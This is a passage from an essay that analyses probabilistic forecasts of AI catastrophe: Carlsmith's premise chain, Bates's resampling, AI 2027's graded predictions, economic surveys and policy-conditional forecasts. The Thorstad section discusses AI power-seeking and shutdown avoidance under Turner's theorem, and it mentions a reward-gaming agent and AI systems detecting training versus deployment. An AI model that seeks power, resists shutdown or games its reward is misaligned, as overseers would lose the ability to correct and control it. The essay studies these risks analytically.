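| Kokotajlo | 77% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 95% | 98% | 44% | 65% |
| Lifland | 65% | 90% | 75% | 90% | 80% | 95% | 30% | 30% |
| Carlsmith | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5% | 5% |
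| Superforecasters | 80% | 90% | 58% | 25% | 5% | 40% | 0.2% | 1% |
| Thorstad | 75% | 20% | 0.1% | 30% | 0.5% | 98% | 0.00002% | 0.00002% |

Everyone in the table assigns the timelines premise a probability between 65% and 85%. Their estimates range from 0.5% to 95% for disempowerment and from 0.1% to 90% for alignment difficulty. People who differ enormously about the overall probability therefore largely agree about when the technology will be possible, so better forecasts of AI's abilities would do little to reduce their disagreement.

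The superforecasters gave higher values than Carlsmith for the first three premises and much lower values for the rest. They gave disempowerment 5%, compared with his 40%, which alone makes their product eight times smaller. They put the chance of AI doing $1 trillion of damage at about 10%, but expected people to regain control.

The Good Judgment forecasters' stated total is about five times the product of their medians. This may be partly because the product of a group's medians need not equal its median total, as in the LEAP panel's forecasts of AGI. Good Judgment also asked the forecasters whether multiplying gave a different answer from a direct estimate, because of concern about the multiple-stage fallacy. Kokotajlo shared that concern, and his stated total was well above the product of his own estimates.

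Carlsmith moved only somewhat towards the superforecasters' estimates. He found few of their written arguments persuasive and was unsure how far to trust their track record for questions decades away. He also regards the catastrophe premise as mostly a matter of ethics, on which forecasting skill gives no special authority. Replacing their 40% for that premise with his 95% would raise the product of their estimates to 0.5%.

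### Uncertainty about each step

So far each step has had a single value. Bates argues in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* that using single values hides how likely it is that the risk is very low. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each of six steps adapted from Carlsmith's, assuming that someone invents AGI. Multiplying the average answers gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe from an out-of-control AGI.

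He then had a computer pick one respondent's answer at random for each step, multiply the six, and repeat this 5,000 times. Bates borrowed the method from a paper on why humanity has seen no sign of aliens. About half the results were below 3%, and about 5% were above 50%. His headline figure is 1.6%, the geometric mean of the odds. A single very low answer makes the whole product low, and high answers on other steps can't offset it because no step can exceed 100%.

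If two steps each have a probability that is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Three of the four are below 10%, which is Bates's point. But the average of all four is 25%, the same as multiplying 50% by 50%. When the probabilities vary independently, uncertainty about them changes the spread of the products but not their mean.

Which figure should a person act on? A commenter called Ross, writing under the forum version of the essay, *Dissolving AI Risk*, argues for the ordinary mean. Suppose the chance of winning a bet is either 1% or 49%, and both are equally likely. The overall chance is 25%, so a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss is worth taking, with an expected gain of $5. The geometric mean of the odds corresponds to about 9%, and anyone who used it would turn the bet down. Ross puts the ordinary mean of Bates's simulated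 results at 9.65%, six times the headline figure. (Since independent draws preserve the mean, the gap between 9.65% and 18.7% suggests that the survey's "averages" were not ordinary ones.)

Bates replied that he cared more about the spread than about any average, and that the useful question is whether we live in a low-risk or a high-risk world. That is a fair point about research priorities, since it would be worth knowing which of the four cases above is real if we could find out with little effort. But Ross is right about the probability itself.

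Randomly drawing each answer from a different person also breaks the link between related answers. Someone who thinks alignment is hard will often also think that a misbehaving AI is hard to contain. If the two steps in the example always took the same value, the products would be 1% or 81%, and the mean would rise from 25% to 41%. Bates's respondents gave an average of 23.2% when asked directly for the overall chance.

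### Thorstad on power-seeking

Carlsmith's values for alignment difficulty and high-impact failures depend partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals may all seek power because power usually helps an agent get what it wants. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that the leading defences of this idea don't establish a version as strong as the chain requires.

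An agent may not pursue power even if power would be useful to it, because agents have more than one goal. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. The chain needs the much stronger claim that an agent will pursue so much power that humanity permanently loses its own, which doesn't follow even if the agent pursues some power.

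One defence of the premise cites cases where training has gone wrong. In one, researchers rewarded a simple software agent for having few visibly dry tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see any. Thorstad answers that such cases mostly involve primitive systems, and that language models understand instructions far better. He told GPT-4o to suppose it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked if it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o said no and gave sensible moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a capable AI would understand what people meant, but much weaker evidence about how it would act, since describing the right thing to do is easier than doing it under pressure.

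The other defence is a theorem that Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 about agents choosing between states of the world. If we shuffle the values an agent places on outcomes among those outcomes in every possible way, at least as many shufflings favour a move that keeps more options open as favour one that keeps fewer. An agent that has been shut down has no options left, so most shufflings favour avoiding shutdown.

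Thorstad replies that counting shufflings gives no probability unless training could easily have produced each of them. There are many more ways to harm an old lady at a crossing than to help her, but this doesn't make a decent person likely to harm her. He also imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can enter but never leave. By the same theorem, most agents would then go to Dreamland. So either adding such a network is an easy fix for the danger, or the number of options is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

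This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast. Getting from "most shufflings" to "most AI systems" requires assuming that training selects values more or less at random, and nobody has given that assumption a probability. But Thorstad's paper doesn't show that APS systems would be safe or give a probability of its own. Someone who had relied on these arguments should lower both probabilities. Halving each would cut Carlsmith's total from 5.1% to 1.3%. Lowering the probability of alignment difficulty to 0.1%, the figure Thorstad gave as a reviewer, would require evidence that ordinary training reliably produces systems that don't seek power.

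### Which links have evidence behind them

In Carlsmith's chain, the premises about timelines and incentives have the strongest evidence. AI systems now carry out long tasks and have settled famous problems in mathematics, and companies earn tens of billions of dollars a year from selling AI. Carlsmith's 2021 estimate of 65% for the timelines premise is out of date. If both premises were certain, multiplying his other estimates would give 9.9%.

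For alignment difficulty and high-impact failures, researchers can at least study existing systems. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) maps Carlsmith's premises to narrower claims, such as that some AI systems will detect whether they are in training or in use, or will develop goals that conflict with human ones. Experiments can test for these in present systems, but researchers must judge how far the results apply to systems that outperform the best people.

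The only evidence on the disempowerment premise comes from analogies. Soares points to Covid-19, which cost trillions of dollars and did not lead governments to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith points to Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, after which the public turned sharply against nuclear power. Neither case provides a frequency that could support an estimate of 5%, 40% or 95%. The probability assigned to the catastrophe premise depends mostly on what one thinks makes a future good, and no observation could settle it.

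Allyn-Feuer and Sanders have measurements for the price and efficiency of chips, though their cost step also depends on the uncertain comparison with the brain. For severe depressions, they use a historical rate of about one in 200 years, or 10% in 20 years, and assume that half of them would delay AGI past 2043. Their values for war and regulation are judgements about how countries would react to an unprecedented invention. They begin their summaries of the reasoning for the algorithms and fast-learning steps with "Hard to say." The probabilities for those two steps multiply to 24%, which reduces the final figure by a factor of about four.

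## Scenarios and forecasts that assume a policy

A forecaster can also tell a story about how events will unfold instead of multiplying a list of premises. Adding an event to the story can never make the whole story more probable, even though the extra detail often makes it feel more likely. Every future that fits the longer story also fits the shorter one. A story of twenty developments, each 90% likely given the ones before it, has only a 12% chance of coming true in full.

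### Why a story can seem likelier than its parts

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic experiments on this in 1983. They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination, and asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of the students, 85% chose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

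Professional analysts have also judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone. At a forecasting conference in 1982, Tversky and Kahneman divided 115 analysts into two groups. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two powers would suspend relations that year. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion and suspension together.

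Gerd Gigerenzer and other psychologists have objected that people may take "probable" to mean "plausible", or may read "bank teller", next to "feminist bank teller", as a bank teller who is not a feminist. This could explain much of the result about Linda. It explains less of the result from the conference, where nobody saw both statements and everyone gave a number. But wording does affect people's answers. Tversky and Kahneman asked people what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. The second figure was higher in 65% of the answers, but in only 25% when the questions asked how many men out of 100 instead of what percentage.

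Mentioning an invasion of Poland probably raised the estimates because it supplied a reason for the suspension. Analysts who read only about the suspension may not have thought of a cause, in which case their 0.14% was too low. Likewise, a detailed story about AI can reasonably raise a reader's probability for a broad event, such as the automation of AI research by 2030, by showing one way it could happen. But it would be a mistake to think the story itself more probable than the broad event.

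### *AI 2027* and its grades

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known scenario of this kind. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, as it automates its own research and builds superintelligence in 2027, and it has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Kokotajlo and colleagues call the scenario their best guess and aim for predictive accuracy, but they also say it depicts one of many possible futures. These claims are consistent because even the most likely detailed path is very unlikely to come true in full.

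Many readers took the title to be the year by which the group thought AGI would probably arrive. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been their most likely single year and that their medians were somewhat later. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 and 2029 15% each, and spreads the other 50% over later years and "never", 2027 is the most likely single year, but the cumulative chance only reaches 50% at the end of 2029. In a comment on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, Kokotajlo says that his median had moved to 2028 before publication, when it was too late to rewrite the story.

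The group graded the scenario in February 2026. For each quantity with a prediction for 2025, they estimated how fast reality had moved compared with the story. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* gives an overall pace of about 65%. These are some of the individual results:

| | In the scenario | In reality |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score on SWE-bench Verified (repairing software), mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
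| Leading company's yearly revenue rate, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The 65% comes from grouping the predictions by subject before averaging. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gives 75%, and their median is 84%, but seven of them concern computing power, which was mostly on schedule. The grade for METR's time horizon also depends on which projection is used for comparison. Progress was at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the group's original model, but at 66% of the pace in the group's published graph, which contained an error.

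The group also bases a new forecast on the grade. In the story, the automation of coding and the rise to superintelligence happen during 2027, which began 21 months after publication. At 65% of the story's pace, 21 months become 32, so these events would begin around the end of 2027 and finish in mid-2029. The group's model moved both dates later, to mid-2028 and mid-2030, because the supply of computing power and researchers grows more slowly in the model.

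By August 2026 the grade had risen to between 70% and 90%, according to *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Some of the rise may be because the group no longer counted the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench. Their largest error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen in the survey they chose to measure it. They suspected the survey was a bad measure, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year earlier. A commenter replied that the group mostly meets people who are excited or worried about AI, and that he trusted the survey more than their impression.

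Other misses are hard to express as a pace. In the story, by mid-2026 China has merged its AI projects and made computing power a high priority, and OpenBrain has secured itself against criminal hackers and disgruntled employees. The group thinks neither had happened. The merger may be late or may never come, and a figure of 75% doesn't distinguish between the two.

In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI's acceleration of AI research was five months ahead of the story. In August, it had been among the measures furthest behind. The new figure rests on METR's estimate for a single company, so it doesn't show that the rest of the story is ahead of schedule, and the two endings have not been tested. But the average pace up to August was a poor predictor of this acceleration, which matters more than any other quantity for the story's later events.

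### Growth with and without rapid progress

Forecasters can also give each of several scenarios a probability and estimate the same quantity conditional on each. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, reports forecasts of this kind for the American economy. The final sample included 69 economists, 52 people working on AI in companies and policy organisations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took participants eight hours on average.

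Respondents considered slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030, in scenarios much like LEAP's. In the rapid one, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone has adopted it. The table gives each group's median forecast of annual growth, averaged over the five years before 2030 or 2050:

| | Overall, 2030 | Given rapid progress, 2030 | Overall, 2050 | Given rapid progress, 2050 |
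| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The paper's abstract summarises the experts' forecasts for 2050 as growth of "around 4%", on the condition of rapid progress. A headline that experts expect AI to bring 4% growth would leave out that condition, to which the average economist gave only a 14% chance. Slow progress got 38.6% and moderate progress 47.4%, and the median growth forecasts for those scenarios were 2.0% and 2.6% by 2030. Treating the medians as averages,

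0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

which matches the economists' overall forecast.

Karger and colleagues publish the probability of each scenario and the growth forecast under it, so a reader who disagrees with the economists' 14% probability of rapid AI progress can substitute another. The survey closed before the proofs and the acceleration of 2026, and someone who has followed them might give rapid progress 60%. If that reader accepts the economists' growth figures and divides the other 40% in the same proportions as they did, overall growth comes to about 2.9%. If the reader were certain of rapid progress, it would rise only to 3.3%. The economists expect companies to take decades to adopt a new technology fully, as they did with electricity, and expect an ageing population and shortages of energy and chips to hold growth back.

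Growth of 3.5% would still be a large change if it lasted. Karger and colleagues calculate that the economy of 2050 would be 25% larger on the economists' rapid path than on their overall path. But 3.5% is far below the 30% yearly growth that some writers on AI consider possible. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that the survey's prominent display of historical data may have kept the forecasts too close to the past.

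### What the economists disagree about

The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people who disagree about AI's economic effects disagree mainly about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, a measure of how widely they are spread. If Y is growth and S is the scenario, then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|S)] + Var(E[Y|S])

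Here E means an average. The first term is the average spread of growth within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' average growth rates. The calculation has four steps.

1. Each economist gives a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile for growth, once overall and once given rapid progress. The researchers fit a bell curve to each set of three.
2. They use the economist's probability of rapid progress to work out what the two curves imply for slow and moderate progress combined. With a 14% chance of rapid progress and averages of 2.5% overall and 3.3% given rapid progress, the average for the other scenarios has to be about 2.4%.
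3. They remove people whose answers imply something impossible, such as a negative variance. Depending on the question, this excludes 11% to 21% of the economists.
4. They pool the curves and split each term of the formula again, into the uncertainty of individual economists and the differences between them.

For growth by 2030, the shares of the total variance are:

| | Individual economists' uncertainty | Differences between economists |
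| --- | --- | --- |
| Within scenarios | 78.7% | 16.1% |
| Between scenarios | 4.9% | 0.3% |

More than four-fifths of the spread would therefore remain if every economist held the same uncertain view. The other 16.4% is disagreement, nearly all of it about what growth will be in a given scenario rather than which scenario will occur. Disagreement about other outcomes follows the same pattern. For the share of adults in the labour force in 2050, disagreement about the outcome within a given scenario accounts for 39.7% of the variance, and disagreement about which scenario will occur accounts for 0.2%.

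The 0.3% is small because the economists expect rapid AI progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, not because they agree about how likely it is. A quarter of them give rapid progress a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter give it 20% or more. Suppose two hypothetical forecasters give it 10% and 40%. If both expect growth of 3% with rapid progress and 2% without it, their overall forecasts are 2.1% and 2.4%. If both instead expect 30% with rapid progress, the same disagreement about AI produces forecasts of 4.8% and 13.2%. The result therefore holds for these economists, but Cunningham could still be right about the wider debate, which includes people who expect explosive growth.

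The scenarios may also hide some disagreement about AI, since one economist may picture "rapid" progress that barely meets the description while another pictures AI far beyond it. Karger and colleagues think this had a limited effect because the written explanations showed fairly consistent assumptions. Where people departed from the description, they mostly assumed faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

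### "As fast as is technically feasible"

Forecasters have not always said what they assume about the decisions of governments and companies. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project said it had been unclear about this. Its documentation implied that its dates for AI milestones allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but its forecasters had not thought much about slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed there would be none. They decided that from then on their dates would be conditional on progress "as fast as is technically feasible", which they considered more informative than guessing how likely various slowdowns were.

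*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* gives these dates for the Automated Coder, the AI that a leading company would keep in preference to its human software engineers:

| | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

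Suppose someone planning her career accepts Kokotajlo's 50% by November 2027 but sees a 30% chance of a slowdown that would reduce it to 10%. (Both of her figures are invented.) Her overall chance is

0.70 × 0.50 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.38

The change also makes the group's older forecasts harder to use. If one forecaster had allowed for slowdowns and another had not, part of the gap between their dates came from answering different questions. Part of any change in one person's date between an early forecast and August 2026 may have the same cause.

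The assumption that AI development won't slow could well prove false. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies must slow the improvement of AI's capabilities. In November, Lifland and colleagues forecast a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 on the assumption of no such slowdown, and in the same post urged companies to pause or substantially slow development. If companies do so, the forecast will be void, like one of de Finetti's called-off bets.

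A slowdown can also be too small to matter much. Amodei later proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model for AI research, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the resulting delays with the AI Futures Project's model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

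| Delay to | 14-day wait | 60-day wait (60 to 90 days for Lifland) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman AI Researcher (Lifland) | about 2 weeks | about 2 months |
| AI able to do nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | about 4 weeks | 3.5 to 5 months |
| Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) | 37 days | 126 days |

The delay can be longer than the wait because the rule applies to each new model in turn. But as Gould and Bostock explain, research continues in the meantime with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. Anthropic also postponed the main training run of its next model by six weeks, while other research continued. Lifland estimates that this postponement delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the forecasting model slightly understates the effect.

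These estimates agree fairly well, but they come from the same family of models, which had assigned less than a 4% chance to the acceleration METR reported in November. If the estimates are roughly right, the full-speed dates remain usable after a company adopts a 14-day wait, but an international pause lasting years would make them useless. A forecaster who gives "a slowdown" a 30% chance therefore has to specify how large it would be.

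### What a policy causes and what its adoption reveals

Modellers estimate the effect of a delay by adding a waiting period to the model and changing nothing else. But when people hear that a real government has adopted a policy, they usually also learn something about the circumstances that led to it, because governments act for reasons.

Sentinel, for example, expected hostilities in Iran to end about ten weeks later if the United States sent in troops than if it didn't. The troops wouldn't necessarily cause the delay, because a government is more likely to send troops when a war is going badly, and such a war would last longer anyway.

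Some respondents in the economic survey expected rapid AI progress to make a universal basic income inevitable. If they are right, news that Congress had passed one would be a sign that AI was displacing many workers, and a forecaster should lower her estimate of employment even if she thinks the payments would not discourage anyone from working. To keep such evidence out of the estimates, Karger and colleagues asked respondents to estimate each policy's effect while ignoring the circumstances in which a government might adopt it. Respondents separately gave the chance of adoption by the end of 2026. The economists' median estimate was that a retraining programme would add 0.1 percentage points to growth.

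#### Conditional prediction markets

In a conditional prediction market, people trade bets that are called off if a stated condition isn't met. Suppose traders can buy two kinds of ticket, each paying $100 if there is a serious AI accident by 2035. The seller refunds the price of the first kind if the government doesn't pause AI development, and of the second kind if it does. The difference between the two prices may not be the effect of a pause.

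In the following invented case, a pause halves the risk whether or not AI systems show alarming signs, but the government is much more likely to pause if they do. The table covers 10,000 imagined futures.

| | Futures | Accidents | Chance of an accident |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alarming signs, pause | 1,600 | 240 | 15% |
| Alarming signs, no pause | 400 | 120 | 30% |
| No alarming signs, pause | 400 | 4 | 1% |
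| No alarming signs, no pause | 7,600 | 152 | 2% |
| All futures with a pause | 2,000 | 244 | 12.2% |
| All futures without a pause | 8,000 | 272 | 3.4% |

Before anyone knows whether there will be alarming signs, well-informed traders will pay $12.20 for the ticket that depends on a pause and $3.40 for the ticket that depends on no pause. Both prices are correct conditional probabilities. Pausing in every future would halve the number of accidents, from 760 to 380, but a minister who compares the two prices will think that pausing more than triples the danger.

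The economist Robin Hanson, who has long proposed that governments choose policies by such markets, argues that the problem is manageable. The price that matters is the one just before the decision. If traders by then know everything the government knows, they learn nothing new from the decision. In the example, if everyone has seen alarming signs, the prices will be $15 with a pause and $30 without one. If everyone knows there are no such signs, they will be $1 and $2. The prices favour the pause in both cases.

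The bias remains when the people deciding have information that traders lack. Hanson's remedies include letting insiders trade, so that prices reflect what they know, and announcing in advance when the decision will be made. A government could also make a small share of its decisions at random, so that the danger would not influence which policy is chosen in those cases.

This defence is good for many business decisions but less convincing for AI policy. If officials had read the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's report and traders had not, traders would reasonably treat a pause as bad news. Officials would struggle to justify insider trading in public, and no government is likely to decide on a national pause by drawing lots.

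Hanson's argument also doesn't apply to a survey conducted today about a pause in 2030, since respondents can't know what will have happened by then. Researchers can ask them to imagine a pause adopted for reasons unrelated to AI, much as Karger and colleagues did with their policies. The answers are then closer to what a government needs to know, but they are harder to check. A government that does pause will probably have a reason related to AI, so what happens afterwards won't directly test the forecast.

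### Whether scenarios should carry probabilities

Climate scientists have argued about whether to give probabilities to futures that depend on human choices. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios of future emissions and deliberately gave none of them a probability. It then used such scenarios to project warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C by 2100.

The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected in *Nature* in 2001 that people preparing for climate change need to know how likely the various outcomes are. If experts refused to give probabilities, he argued, users would supply their own with less knowledge. Users' probabilities could differ substantially. A planner who thinks every value in the range is equally likely will put the chance of more than 4.5°C at 30%. One who thinks the middle is most likely, with the probability falling in a straight line to zero at both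 ends, will put it at 17%.

Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that emissions depend on social and political choices, for which there are no repeated experiments or measured frequencies. They argued that probabilities based on expert opinion would hide how little anyone knew. They also pointed out that any one scenario, with all its details, has a negligible chance of coming true.

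Their last point follows from the conjunction rule, but Schneider could avoid it by asking for the probability of a range of emissions instead of a single detailed scenario. Their argument about choice is stronger for a government deciding on its own emissions than for an engineer deciding how high to build a sea wall, who can't control world emissions but has to plan for them. The AI Futures Project combines the two positions by giving probabilities for technical progress but none for deliberate slowdowns. Readers who, like the engineer, have to plan for decisions they don't control must therefore supply the missing probabilities themselves, as Schneider predicted.

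## Deep uncertainty and the chance that the model is wrong

A forecaster can state every assumption about policy and still mislead readers, because the reasoning itself may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability is always conditional on the argument behind it being sound. If X is the event and A is the statement that the argument is sound, the calculation gives P(X|A). Anyone who has to act needs P(X), which is

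P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Take the ten-step chain that gave transformative AGI a 0.4% chance of arriving by 2043. Suppose a reader thinks the argument is 80% likely to be sound, and would give AGI a 15% chance if it turned out to be flawed. Then

0.80 × 0.004 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.0032 + 0.03 ≈ 0.033

The reader's overall probability is 3.3%, eight times the published figure, and nine-tenths of it comes from the second term. More work on the ten steps would hardly matter. If they had multiplied to 0.04% instead, the total would still be 3.0%. It depends much more on the reader's own two numbers:

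| Chance that the argument is sound | Total, with 5% if it isn't | With 15% | With 45% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 0.6% | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| 80% | 1.3% | 3.3% | 9.3% |
| 50% | 2.7% | 7.7% | 22.7% |

Soundness is also usually a matter of degree. If the only mistake in the chain were that the 16% for cost should have been 32%, the right answer would be 0.8%, far below 15%. Ord and colleagues partly allow for this by asking whether an argument is adequate for its purpose, rather than correct in every detail. A reader can also count the same doubt twice. The 16% already includes the possibility that the comparison with the brain is wrong by a factor of ten thousand in either direction, so doubt about that comparison is not another reason to distrust the total.

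### Where arguments go wrong

Ord and colleagues were mainly concerned with very small probabilities. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw is also one in a thousand, the overall chance is just over one in a million. Their figure for flaws is low. They cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted.

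An argument can fail through its background theory, its model of the particular case, or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was too low because physicists did not yet know about radioactivity, which heats the planet from inside. The designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954 had the right theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. People make calculation errors even when lives are at stake, and studies of hospitals suggest that staff get 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong.

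Small chances of error add up over a long argument. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven used an argument of about 30 steps to put the chance of destroying the Earth below two in a billion a year. If each step had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3% chance of failing, more than a million times the risk it calculated. After the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the analysis. It had treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be here to observe the outcome if the Earth had been destroyed.

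The correction hardly affects a moderate probability when the argument is as reliable as a good physics paper. Arguments about future AI are much less reliable, so the correction matters at every level of probability, and it lowers high estimates. With the same 80% and 15%, it reduces Soares's 77% estimate for an AI catastrophe to 65%.

The correction is easy to abuse, however. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal imagines asking a friend for the chance that the Yellowstone supervolcano will have a giant eruption within 50 years. The friend knows nothing about volcanoes, thinks it would be overconfident to rule the eruption out, and says 5%. The scientific estimate is about 0.007%. The formula gives a similarly mistaken answer of 3% if we assume an 80% chance that the scientific estimate is right and a 15% chance of an eruption if it is wrong. The 15%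 is absurd here because, even if geologists have made an error, Yellowstone has still gone many centuries without a giant eruption. There is no such record for AGI, which makes 15% harder both to dismiss and to defend.

A second argument can reduce the chance of being wrong if it doesn't share the weaknesses of the first. Physicists argued that any black holes made by the Large Hadron Collider would evaporate. They also argued that if such black holes were stable and dangerous, cosmic rays would have made them too, and those black holes would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. The AI Futures Project hoped its three anchors would give similar protection, but the anchors shared most of their later steps.

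### Adjusting a model by judgement

Members of the AI Futures Project don't simply publish what their model produces. For the August 2026 update, Halstead thought that the model was too confident in giving the Automated Coder a 70% chance by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035, and reduced these to 60% and 80%. One way to arrive at the same figures is to give the model an 80% chance of being sound, and otherwise to expect the milestone by those dates with probabilities of 20% and 40%:

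0.80 × 0.70 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.60

0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.80

Halstead published only the adjusted figures, and many combinations of assumptions give the same results. Readers therefore can't tell how much he distrusts the model or how strongly he expects a long delay if it fails.

Lifland also moved his dates later, to allow for mistakes he couldn't identify and for the possibility that a shortage of data would slow progress. He had done the same with the timeline model for *AI 2027*, which put the superhuman coder in December 2028, while his own median was 2030. He now thinks 2030 looks more accurate. He made a smaller adjustment this time because the group had tested the new model more thoroughly. Kokotajlo moved the new model's date only one month earlier.

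METR's November report on Anthropic then suggested that AI was speeding up research more than the model had allowed for. Lifland and Halstead had both, on balance, moved the coding milestone later, but an unnoticed mistake can just as easily make a model's forecast of progress too slow.

### The case against extinction probabilities in policy

Governments should perhaps ignore forecasts that depend so much on judgement. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that they should ignore estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. In their view, a state that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, and a probability can't provide one unless the forecaster can explain it. They consider three ways a forecaster might explain such a probability.

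One way to estimate a probability is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from a reference class, such as other drivers in the same city, and choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution, and accidents with many deaths as reference classes for AI. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't learn from any of these whether anyone will build a superintelligence or lose control of one.

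Another method is to calculate from a reliable theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, can extrapolate to large ones, and can use physics to estimate how large an impact would ruin the world's harvests. The closest equivalent for AI is comparing its computation with the brain's, which is much less reliable and has no bearing on whether people would lose control of AI.

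Even good data may not cover the event being forecast. titotal extrapolates from the pattern in 13,000 terrorist attacks to an attack that kills everyone, and estimates a three-in-a-billion chance of one over 50 years. The pattern held as death tolls rose a thousandfold, but the extrapolation assumes that it would hold as they rose another ten-millionfold. If the trend curved slightly downwards, the estimate could be a thousand times smaller.

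That leaves judgement, with the forecaster's record as the reason to trust it. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about rare events was that such records can't show who is good at estimating them. They also point to how far apart the estimates were in the 2022 tournament. These are the chances that participants gave to AI causing human extinction by 2100:

| | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
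| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, the participants' written reasons were mostly speculation anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet to help its computers run and accidentally kill everyone. The public's answers varied even more. In a Forecasting Research Institute test that titotal quotes, the graduates' median estimate for extinction by AI was 2% when given as a percentage but 1 in 30 million when given as odds.

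Narayanan and Kapoor suspect most estimates are too high. People who think AI is extremely powerful are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about existential risk are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out the reasons why estimates might be too low, because they think the burden of proof lies with whoever wants to restrict AI. That political principle is defensible, but it gives no reason to think the true probability is low.

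They do not object to governments using forecasts of AI's abilities or economic effects, provided that the milestone is meaningful. Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the figure but thought the question's definition of parity, which was based on scores in graduate exams, was too weak a test to guide policy.

### What refusing to give a number implies

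Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, replied that people who avoid probabilities still make forecasts, but in vaguer words. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk, and Hickman asked by how much.

In Hickman's example, one person puts the chance of extinction by AI at one in a million and another puts it at 10%. Then a cyberattack carried out with AI shuts down the American power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1% chance, raises their extinction estimate to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80% chance, raises theirs only to 10.2%. How much each person updates shows more about how they see AI than their original estimate did.

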